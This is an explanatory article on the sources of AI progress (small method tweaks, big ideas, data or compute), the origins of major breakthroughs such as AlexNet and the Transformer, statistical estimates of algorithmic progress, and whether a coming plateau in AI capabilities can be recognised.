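# Whether AI advances by small variations on known ideas, and whether a coming plateau can be recognised

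## The two questions and the main positions

People who forecast artificial intelligence disagree about what moves the field forward. Some think that advances in the most capable systems are mostly small changes to methods every competent laboratory already knows, and that rivals soon copy these changes. Others think most progress comes from a few large ideas, new data, or more computing power. Forecasters also disagree about whether a coming plateau can be recognised. Many technologies improve slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they near a limit, and it is disputed whether anyone can tell during the quick period that it is about to end.

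Most of the evidence on both questions comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### How companies make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the fragment that actually came next, then adjusts each parameter slightly so that the right fragment would have had a higher probability. After trillions of fragments, the network predicts text well. This requires a fair amount of grammar, general knowledge and programming, which is why the network is also useful for other tasks.

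Later training shapes what the model does with this ability, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from people comparing answers or from software that can check them. The machine-learning researcher Jack Morris gives calculators and compilers as examples of such software in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. Developers call a language model a "reasoning model" if it has learned in this way to work through a problem at length before it answers.

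A model's capability depends on compute, data and methods. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Data is mostly text from the web, but developers also pay experts to write examples, and they train models on the output of other models, which is called distillation. Methods are harder to define. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) sorts changes in method into five groups: changes to the core learning algorithm, techniques that let a model take in long documents, engineering that fits training to particular chips, better data, and changes whose value is hard to express as a saving in compute, such as reasoning or the handling of images.

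Algorithmic progress means improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. Data is on that list of methods because a cleaner dataset can reduce the compute needed, just as a better network design can. The line between methods and compute is also blurry. In an example from Byrnes, a company's chips do useful work at 60% of their rated speed. The company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then work it back up to 60%. Someone could count this recovery as a 1.5-fold gain from better methods. Byrnes would attribute the whole episode to compute, because the company ends with the same efficiency and more chips, and recording both the extra chips and the 1.5-fold gain would count the same thing twice. Part of the argument about where progress comes from is about how to classify such gains.

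### Two senses of "incremental"

Writers who call an advance incremental may mean that the idea modifies or recombines known methods (incremental by descent) or that the gain is small (incremental by effect). The usual measure of this gain is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to achieve the same result without the new method.

Suppose a laboratory changes one line in a training recipe that the whole field has used for years, so that the model trains on the easiest texts first, and it reaches the same error with a tenth of the compute. This change is about as incremental by descent as a change can be, but its effect is large, a compute-equivalent gain of 10. Suppose also that a rival spends two years on a network design that is not based on any earlier one, and that this design saves only 3% of the compute, which makes it new by descent but incremental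 by effect.

The laboratory would still have to show that reordering the texts caused the improvement. It could run an ablation, training the model again with that one line put back and everything else held fixed. It should also repeat the comparison at several sizes, because the gain might be 10 in a large training run and close to nothing in a small one. An improvement is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute, so no single number describes how much it helped.

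Arguments often shift between the two senses. The economist Robin Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, gave several reasons to doubt that any team would find a hugely powerful new design for AI. One was the lore among older AI researchers that proposed new architectures nearly always rearrange old ones. Another was that, according to studies of innovation, most of the value comes from many small innovations. The first is a claim about descent and the second is about effect. The laboratory with the reordered texts would fit the first claim but be an exception to the second.

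### Where progress comes from

Hanson most clearly holds the view that small improvements accumulate and account for most progress. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he frames the question as one of "lumpiness", whether progress comes in large chunks or a steady stream, and answers that innovation is mostly lots of little things with a few bigger ones now and then. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has described a similar mixture. In a 2025 passage quoted by Byrnes, Amodei says that every frontier company regularly finds many "compute multipliers", often small ones of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and once in a while very large ones of about 10. Multipliers compound, so about thirteen small ones equal one very large one. Whether the small ones contribute more overall depends on how many a company finds for each large one and whether they keep their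 full value when combined, and Amodei's description alone doesn't establish either.

Byrnes leans towards the view that progress comes from a few large ideas, at least for the core learning algorithm. He gives great weight to the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use, and much less to the refinements since. He thinks that people who set out to do something in machine learning soon get close to the best that the available data and hardware allow, and that a large gain after that has to come from doing something different. The opposing school, as he describes it, expects a huge number of improvements that would take thousands of person-years to find and would together multiply efficiency many times. Byrnes holds his view loosely. He says that he has never trained a language model, and he also thinks that better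 data and the move to reasoning have mattered a good deal.

A third camp puts new data ahead of new ideas. Morris argues that each big breakthrough let old methods use a new source of data, so he sees the breakthroughs as incremental changes in method that had large effects. Byrnes cites Beren Millidge's essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, whose title is its thesis. The dispute between this camp and the others is partly about labels. A team that trains a small model on a large model's answers is using a known technique to make a new dataset, so any improvement could be credited to either the technique or the data.

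Another position attributes progress mainly to compute. Hanson argued in 2011 that AI mostly succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods at larger scale. He considered this consistent with his view that AI advances through small improvements, since he expected large future minds to get their powers mainly from content and computing resources, with new architecture adding little. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which reviews his predictions, agrees with him on this point and treats the growth of compute as perhaps the central trend in AI since 2012, while allowing that algorithms matter too. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) also names growth in training compute as a key driver of recent breakthroughs. Scale-dependence complicates a pure compute view. If a network design is worth more the more compute it gets, then the design and the compute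 produced the gain together, and there is no obviously right way to divide the credit between them.

The dispute is older than language models, and its best-known form set Hanson against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who expected an AI to improve itself within weeks or hours to a level far above everyone else. They were already arguing about it in the 1990s. Hanson argued that if half a dozen big insights made up most of AI, they would fit on one page, and whoever understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone alive. Yudkowsky (1998), in an email headed *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, replied that the insight behind general relativity fits into two sentences but takes years to understand, and that big insights mattered as well as small ones. According to Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the two debated at length on the blog Overcoming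 Bias in late 2008 and again live in June 2011. Hanson thought the key issue was how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking were. Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter far more than hardware, and he expected each project to keep its own improvements because rival designs would be too different to share them. Hanson expected designs to converge and improvements to spread. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, took the gradualist side for a different reason: a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky answered that the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that could fly at all, rather than enlarging one that had failed. Christiano's claim is about how smoothly results improve, and it does not require that many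 small ideas cause the improvement. Byrnes vaguely associates him with the school that expects people to reach the efficiency ceiling quickly.

### Whether anyone can see a plateau coming

A plateau is a lasting fall in the rate of progress on a stated measure, so a few quiet months between model releases do not count. Some measures also flatten because of their own limits, such as the maximum score of 100% on a test.

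Two measures come up most often. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for each major model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that the length of each of 228 software tasks is the time a professional engineer takes to do it, and that a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has an estimated horizon of 4 minutes. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score per model.

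The shape in dispute is the S-curve, or sigmoid. It speeds up, passes an inflection point at which it stops speeding up and starts to slow, and then approaches a ceiling, which mathematicians call an asymptote, without passing it. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, uses an epidemic as the classic case: each patient infects others and the total multiplies, until few people remain who can still catch the disease. That shortage of new patients is an example of damping, the general word for whatever slows growth as the ceiling nears. In the logistic curve, the best-known S-curve, damping has an exact form. The level *y* grows at the rate

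*r* · *y* · (1 − *y*/*K*)

where *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the proportional growth rate far below it. While *y* is small the bracket stays close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The inflection point comes at half the ceiling, and from there the shrinking bracket outweighs the growing *y*.

Some researchers think a coming plateau can be recognised from the curve of AI progress. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fit a sigmoid to METR's time horizons, estimating its ceiling, steepness and timing, and argue from the fit that AI may plausibly plateau soon. This inference works only if data from the models released so far can be used to estimate a ceiling that none of them has reached.

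Anyone who doubts this can extend the existing trend, as *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* does when it projects METR's 2019–2025 trend to 2030. Alexander suggests that people who know nothing about what produces a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has, but he means this as a fallback.

Alexander would rather study the process behind the curve. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads, and how many people can still catch it, can forecast the slowdown while cases are still multiplying. For AI, the equivalent knowledge is patchy. Forecasters know what data centres cost and how they work, but are unsure how long researchers will keep inventing ways around data shortages. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its compute, size or data, and Alexander considers it an open mystery why they hold at all.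 People who agree that this process is the right thing to study can still disagree about whether anyone understands it well enough to predict when a plateau will come.

### Why one answer depends on the other

Alexander's example of the airspeed record shows how the two questions are connected. By his account, the record climbed through three or four generations of technology, from propellers through turbojets to ramjets. Engineers improved each kind of engine until it neared its limit, and then a better kind replaced it. Ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h, nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor, and the record has stood since. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve to propeller aircraft could have correctly predicted their top speed but missed the faster records that jets later set.

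Ge, Bastani and Bastani describe AI progress in a similar way. They hypothesise that the abilities that come from larger models and more data have already levelled off, and that rapid gains in reasoning kept the overall curve rising for a while longer. If each method does have its own S-curve, the overall curve keeps rising as long as new methods arrive before the old ones level off, so the forecast depends on where new methods come from.

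A forecaster who attributes AI progress to compute can look at budgets, chip production and electricity supply, which companies plan years ahead. One who attributes it to data will ask what large source remains unused. If progress comes mostly from small improvements, the forecaster can check whether researchers still find them as often and of the same size. Byrnes points out that some kinds of improvement have hard limits, since a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity. The speed of copying also matters, because quick copying leaves more groups able to find the next improvement. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, let other groups copy much of the previous improvement. A forecaster who attributes progress to a few large ideas has the least evidence to use, because a long flat stretch might be the ceiling or the wait for the next idea, and the two can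 look the same until that idea arrives.

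## Where the ideas behind the largest advances came from

Morris names four big breakthroughs behind today's language models: deep image recognition in 2012, the Transformer in 2017, training on human preferences in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. Others would choose a slightly different list, but few would leave any of these out. All four had large effects, but how incremental they were in origin depends on which earlier methods went into them and how old those methods were.

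### Deep image recognition

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered an annual contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each entry had five guesses per photograph, and an error meant that all five were wrong. Their neural network, now known as AlexNet, had an error rate of 16.4% when they trained it only on the contest's images and averaged the predictions of five versions. The best rival entry had an error rate of 26.2%.

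AlexNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, so that a detector for a wheel works wherever the wheel is. Kunihiko Fukushima published a network of this kind in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one to read handwritten postcodes in 1989. They used backpropagation, which works backwards from the network's error to find how much each parameter contributed to it. Researchers had known this procedure well since 1986.

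A few parts were newer. AlexNet's neurons output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged, which speeds up training. Hinton and a student had recommended this kind of neuron in 2010. Hinton's group introduced dropout a few months before the contest. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step so that the network can't depend on any one neuron. Other groups had already trained convolutional networks on graphics chips (GPUs), and a Swiss team won smaller image contests that way in 2011.

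The Toronto team mostly added size. Their network had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection that had been public since 2009. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*) that all the compute still came from two GPUs. In an earlier interview with Patel, when he was still OpenAI's chief scientist, Sutskever called the work "a new understanding of very old things".

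### The Transformer

Before 2017 the best translation programs used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary, a list of numbers, from each word to the next. The most successful kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory), dates from 1997. Its weakness in translation was that a long sentence had to fit into one summary.

Attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2014, got around this. For each word of the translation, the network calculates a weight for every word of the original sentence and takes a weighted average of the information stored at those words. In the Transformer's version, the network computes three lists of numbers for each position in a text, called a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight that position *i* gives to position *j* is

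*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of the query. The numerator is large when the query at *i* matches the key at *j*, and the denominator makes the weights add up to 1. The result for position *i* is the average of all the values, weighted by *w*ᵢⱼ. In "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", a trained network might give "trophy" a high weight when it processes "it".

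In that example the words of a single text attend to each other, which researchers call self-attention. Two groups had published forms of it in 2016. One was at Google and included Jakob Uszkoreit, who later co-wrote the Transformer paper. Its model already worked without recurrence on a smaller task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Residual connections came from image recognition. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft showed that very deep networks train much better if each layer outputs *x* + *f*(*x*) instead of *f*(*x*), where *x* is the layer's input and *f* its calculation. Each layer then only has to learn a correction to its input, and during backpropagation the error signal can pass through the "*x* +" part without shrinking. Other researchers had tried a more complicated version of this idea a few months earlier.

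Layer normalisation, which Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Hinton published in 2016, is a modification of batch normalisation, from 2015. It keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range by subtracting the mean of the numbers at a position and dividing by their standard deviation. It then applies a scale and an offset that the network learns. The Transformer applies layer normalisation after every residual connection.

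So nearly all the parts were between one and three years old when Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need* in 2017. They added the division by √*d*, which keeps the weights from becoming too extreme, and the use of several sets of attention weights side by side. Their biggest change was to remove recurrence, which the field had regarded as the core of a language system, and keep attention, which it had regarded as an accessory.

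Removing recurrence mattered because a GPU is fast only when it can do thousands of calculations at once, and a recurrent network can't start on word 500 until it has finished word 499. In training, a Transformer handles all 500 positions together. However, comparing every position with every other takes computation that grows with the square of the text's length. Removing recurrence also removed all information about word order, because a weighted average is the same whatever the order of its terms. The team therefore added a signal to each word that encodes its position. A Facebook group had used a different form of this technique a few months earlier.

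Judged by its parts, the Transformer is about as much a recombination of known ideas as AlexNet. But a list of parts leaves out the decision about what to discard, and Sutskever, in the earlier interview with Patel, singled out the Transformer as the kind of advance that was "not obvious for almost anyone".

### Human preferences and reasoning

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from people's comparisons of its answers. The company's contractors ranked several answers to the same request. OpenAI then trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* such that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

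1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Finally, it used those scores for reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published the formula in 1952. The whole method dates to at least 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues used it to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. OpenAI applied it to language models in 2019 and to summaries of text in 2020. Morris writes that, to his knowledge, the method began with the InstructGPT paper, but that paper appeared five years after Christiano's work. InstructGPT extended the method from one task at a time to whatever customers asked for.

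The origins of reasoning models are harder to trace, because OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024 without publishing its training method. Outsiders rely mostly on the Chinese company DeepSeek, which described how it built its own reasoning model, R1, a few months later. Sutskever described the basic method to Patel as it appears from outside. The model may take thousands of steps to reach a solution, and the solution's score is then used as the training signal for every step.

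Ronald Williams published the mathematics for this kind of update in 1992. In January 2022, Google researchers showed that language models do better on arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt includes examples worked out step by step. Another group that year trained a model on its own step-by-step solutions, using those that had led to correct answers. So the parts were between two and 32 years old. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI added a much larger training run and whatever it took to make one work. The gains on mathematics and programming tests were large.

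### Morris's case for data

Morris argues in his Freethink essay that the mechanisms behind all four breakthroughs existed by the 1990s. The pre-training objective goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the reinforcement learning behind the last two breakthroughs goes back to 1992. Attention and residual connections came later, so his claim fits the learning methods better than the network designs. He therefore credits new data, and names a source for each breakthrough: AlexNet used ImageNet, the Transformer used text from the web, preference training used human judgements, and reasoning models used verifiers such as compilers. After each breakthrough, researchers rushed to use up the new source and to get more out of it with small tricks.

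Morris does credit research with making models cheaper, through work such as FlashAttention, a better way to use a chip's memory, and speculative decoding, a technique for producing text faster. But he thinks the larger advances would have come anyway. Without AlexNet, some other network would have done well on ImageNet, and without the Transformer, the field might have settled for LSTMs or for state-space models, a newer relative of recurrent networks. He cites a team that spent about a year adjusting a state-space model in hundreds of ways until it performed about as well as a Transformer trained on the same data. Morris takes this as a hint that a dataset limits what any method can learn from it. He expects the next breakthrough to come from video, since people upload about 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute, or from robots' sensors.

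The image contest allows a fairly direct test of whether the gain came from data or method. Entrants in 2010 and 2011 already had more than a million labelled photographs from ImageNet. The winners, using other methods, had error rates of about 28% and 26%, and the runner-up in 2012 was still at 26%. AlexNet's improvement to 16.4% on the same kind of data therefore came from its method, which was old but needed someone to believe in it and make it run on GPUs.

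Web text is a similar case. In 2007, Google researchers used up to two trillion words of it to build a language model for translation. The model counted how often short sequences of words occurred and predicted each word from the few before it. It improved translations but could do nothing like what ChatGPT does. The text was available ten years before the Transformer, but researchers lacked a method, and enough compute, to extract more than short-range counts from it. Morris's guess about LSTMs does have some support. In early 2018, months before Google's better-known Transformer model BERT, two groups pre-trained LSTMs on large amounts of text and set records on many language tests. But controlled comparisons suggest that LSTMs would have fallen further and further behind Transformers as compute grew a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

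Human preference data did not exist until somebody had a use for it. OpenAI paid about 40 contractors to write and rank answers because a method was ready to turn rankings into a training signal. Sutskever told Patel that people's judgements train only the reward function, which then scores the far larger amount of material that the model generates itself. Compilers, which can act as verifiers, have existed since the 1950s, but a verifier is useful for training only if the model sometimes gets the right answer, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. Earlier models mostly failed, and verifiers became useful once pre-trained models were stronger.

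Morris seems right that each breakthrough depended on a new supply of data and that the learning methods were decades old. But "unlocking" the data took an idea, more compute, or both in each case. The state-space result is also weak evidence for an upper bound, because it shows only that two good designs reached about the same level after one team spent a year working towards the other's score. A third design might beat both. Human learning is a reason to think so, since a fifteen-year-old has learned from a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model.

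### The case that new ideas are needed

That comparison is central to Sutskever's current argument. He left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company with no product. In the 2025 interview with Patel, he divided the recent past into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. He said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment, since applying more compute and data to the same method was nearly certain to produce a better model. Everyone then did the same thing, until there were more companies than ideas. But pre-training data is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He therefore thinks the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

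The problem Sutskever most wants solved is that models generalise far worse than people. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. Sutskever accepts that evolution prepared people for vision and movement, but he argues that it can't have prepared them for mathematics and programming, which they also learn quickly and reliably. He infers that people have a better learning method. He said that he has ideas about what it is but couldn't discuss them.

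His views on how new ideas descend from old ones are surprisingly compatible with Morris's. In the earlier interview with Patel, he expected the next paradigm to integrate ideas from the past, and he said that a breakthrough often consists of noticing a desirable property that something had all along. For example, he considered it a giant conceptual breakthrough to realise that a large neural network trained with backpropagation can do a great many things. Neither the network nor backpropagation was new, but for a long time people just didn't see what they could do together. He guessed that without Hinton and the other pioneers the discovery would have been delayed by about a year, since GPUs would have kept improving and made it easier, though he added that nobody can re-run the world.

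He also thinks testing ideas takes little compute. By his account, no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs. Patel objected that people adopted the Transformer only after it had worked at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. By July 2026 he wanted more compute himself. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reported that he said he had research that deserved to be scaled, and that a deal with the chipmaker Nvidia was to raise his company's training capacity about tenfold. The company had still given no public demonstration. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported an investor's claim that the company's first model was days away, and speculation that the model could update its own parameters while reading. Sutskever kept silent, so outsiders can't yet check whether he has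 the idea he says is needed.

LeCun, whose 1989 network was AlexNet's ancestor, goes further and wants to replace language models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build "world models" at his start-up AMI. At a lecture in Paris that September, he said language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He grants that they do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. He thinks this isn't enough because most information about the physical world is much harder to predict than language, according to 凤凰网's account of his October talk in Seoul, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He says a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, but no company has built a car that drives itself everywhere.

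LeCun's alternative is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A program that tried to predict every pixel of a video would waste effort on details nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves. JEPA converts what it has seen, and what comes next, into shorter internal descriptions and predicts the second from the first, so it can omit those details. JEPA also builds on earlier work. LeCun helped develop a 1993 system that checked signatures by comparing such descriptions.

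LeCun supports his case with a calculation from an undated interview, cited in 杨 (2026), *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large model trains on nearly all the public text on the internet, which is 20 to 30 trillion tokens (word fragments) of about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which adds up to roughly 115 terabytes. So the child has received at least as much raw data through vision alone as the model has from text.

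But the volume of data is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from it. What we see changes little from one moment to the next, and children born blind grow up to reason perfectly well. Discussing LeCun's example of the learner driver, Sutskever told Patel that a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety, yet can already recognise cars well enough to drive. He suspects that evolution supplied much of that ability. The two men disagree about which idea is missing. LeCun wants a system that can learn from a richer source, which is close to Morris's hope for video, while Sutskever wants one that can learn more from less data. Both run companies whose investors are betting that the present approach will fall short.

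### Choosing cases and counting papers

We cannot tell from these histories how often large advances come from recombining old methods. Almost any idea has ancestors if one looks hard enough, and the answer depends on how finely one divides it. The Transformer is a rearrangement if it is described as attention plus residual connections plus normalisation, but it had almost no precedent as a translation system without recurrence or convolution. The cases were also chosen because they succeeded. Hinton and two colleagues published capsule networks, a proposed improvement on convolutional networks, in the same year as the Transformer. Capsule networks attracted a lot of attention but never caught on, so lists of breakthroughs leave them out, along with the thousands of recombinations that gained nothing. Without counting the failures, we cannot tell whether new ideas or rearrangements are more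 likely to succeed.

Citation studies avoid this selection by counting every paper in a database. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their index looks at later work and is

(*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

where *F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both, and *R* the number that cite only its references. If everyone stops citing a paper's predecessors, it scores 1. If everyone cites it together with them, it scores −1. With 30, 50 and 20 papers in the three groups, the score is −0.2. In the physical sciences the average, measured five years after publication, fell from 0.36 for papers of 1945 to 0 for those of 2010. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed about constant, so the average fell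 because the number of other papers grew.

Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science* that the reported decline comes from bad records. If the database lists no references for a paper, *B* and *R* are both zero and the index becomes *F*/*F*, the maximum score of 1, however derivative the paper is. Such records are more common for older work, and most of these papers do have references that the database missed. Park, Leahey and Funk have replied that a decline remains when they leave these records out. Reference lists have also become longer over the decades, so a later paper is more likely to cite one of an earlier paper's references, which lowers the earlier paper's score even if the science is just as original. These problems make the index weak evidence that ideas in general are becoming more incremental.

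It is weaker still for AI. In Park and colleagues' data, the score for the category closest to AI, patents in computers and communications, fell from 0.30 in 1980 to 0.06 in 2010, but that series stops two years before AlexNet. The index also measures how later authors cite, which can differ from where an idea came from. A paper made entirely of known parts would score 1 if later papers all cited it and none cited the sources of those parts. *A narrowing of AI research?*, by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos (2020), did study AI papers, but it measured the variety of their topics. It found that variety had stopped growing and that papers with company authors were less varied than academic ones, which fits Sutskever's complaint that everyone started doing the same thing. Neither measure can cover work that companies keep secret, including the method behind o1.

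## Statistical estimates of how much better methods contributed

To estimate the contribution of better methods, researchers have compared hundreds of past models statistically. They estimate how much of the improvement in performance came from growth in compute and data, and attribute the rest to better methods. Economists estimate technological progress in much the same way, as the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't account for.

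### Reading progress from release dates

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's publication date, number of parameters *N*, number of training tokens *D* and loss on standard texts such as Wikipedia articles. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The researchers began with a known scaling law:

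*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. To bring in better methods, the researchers assumed that each parameter and each token counts for more as the years pass. A dataset of *D* tokens in year *Y* then works as well as one of

*D* · exp(*b*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

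tokens did in a reference year *Y*₀, where *b* is the rate of improvement. Parameters have a similar rate of their own. The researchers then looked for the constants that best matched all the models. If two models have the same *N* and *D* but the later one has a lower loss, the equation can explain the difference only by the date, so the date stands in for better methods.

Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so savings in parameters (*N*) and data (*D*) multiply. If the parameters needed for a given loss halved every 24 months and the data needed halved every 12, the compute needed would halve every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8. The actual estimate was a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At 8.4 months, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 each year.

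Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that better methods improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive. Their data don't show even a 10,000-fold gain, partly because nobody in 2014 trained a model large enough for the comparison. The compute developers used grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it contributed more than methods did. The estimate covers only pre-training.

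Two of the same researchers, Erdil and Besiroglu, had already applied this approach to image recognition in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet halved about every nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. They also estimated how much methods, compute and data each contributed to the improvement. A factor's contribution depends on the order in which the factors are upgraded, since extra compute may help more once the methods are better. They therefore used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. By this measure, methods account for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a network with residual connections, and compute for 35%. For the much larger BiT-L, methods account for 41%, compute for 47% and data for 12%. In language,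 Ho and colleagues attribute only 5 to 40% of the improvement to methods, and the rest to the growth of models and datasets. The averaging is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't show what would have happened if one factor had stayed fixed.

A simpler approach is to choose a score and track how much compute models need to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this at OpenAI in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. But Erdil and Besiroglu showed that the estimated rate can vary about tenfold depending on the score chosen. Early networks could reach an easy score with a little more compute but might never have reached a hard one with any realistic amount, so choosing a hard score makes better methods look responsible for almost all of the progress.

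### Why the current estimates differ

Most estimates since then are higher. In December 2025, Anson Ho and another group of colleagues published *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which uses the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of loss. Their equation is

score = *k* · log(compute) + *b*

where *b* represents the quality of a model's methods. They estimated *k* from families of models that a company had trained at several sizes with the same methods, then used it to calculate *b* for all the other models. The result was a sixfold saving a year. But *k* came from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama family, and much of the uncertainty comes from that step.

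Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated about threefold in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. The highest figures are in Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on this index, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. On an average weighted towards the scores he trusted most, it falls about 60-fold.

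The individual lines range from a twofold fall to a 30,000-fold fall, so the method is very sensitive to which models are in the data. One critic suspected that a few extravagant training runs, such as xAI's for Grok 3, made every later model look efficient. When Scher left out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the average dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew that point but kept others: developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and reasoning models get some of their extra ability by using more compute on each answer, which this measure ignores. Scher's best guess was 20-fold.

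In February 2026, Ho reviewed this work in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He guessed that, with post-training included, the compute needed to reach a given capability now falls about tenfold a year, but he said his guess could easily change.

| Estimate | Approach | Fall in compute needed each year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Fitted equation, loss on text | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
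| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Fitted equation, benchmarks | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Fitted equation | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Cheapest model at each score | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× around a best guess of 20× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement from all of these | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The range for the 2024 estimate comes from a later calculation with updated data, so it is wider than the published interval. All five ranges overlap, so the estimates may disagree less than their central figures do.

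The estimates also measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly other developers can reproduce an existing ability with less compute. Progress at the frontier is how much better the best model could become with the same compute. Catch-up can be much faster, because followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original BERT's performance with about 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. Scher includes distilled models because followers do use this shortcut. The Rosetta Stone paper tries to exclude them from its main estimate, although companies often don't disclose which of their models are distilled.

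Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, but prices reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers as well as better methods.

### When better methods go with larger models

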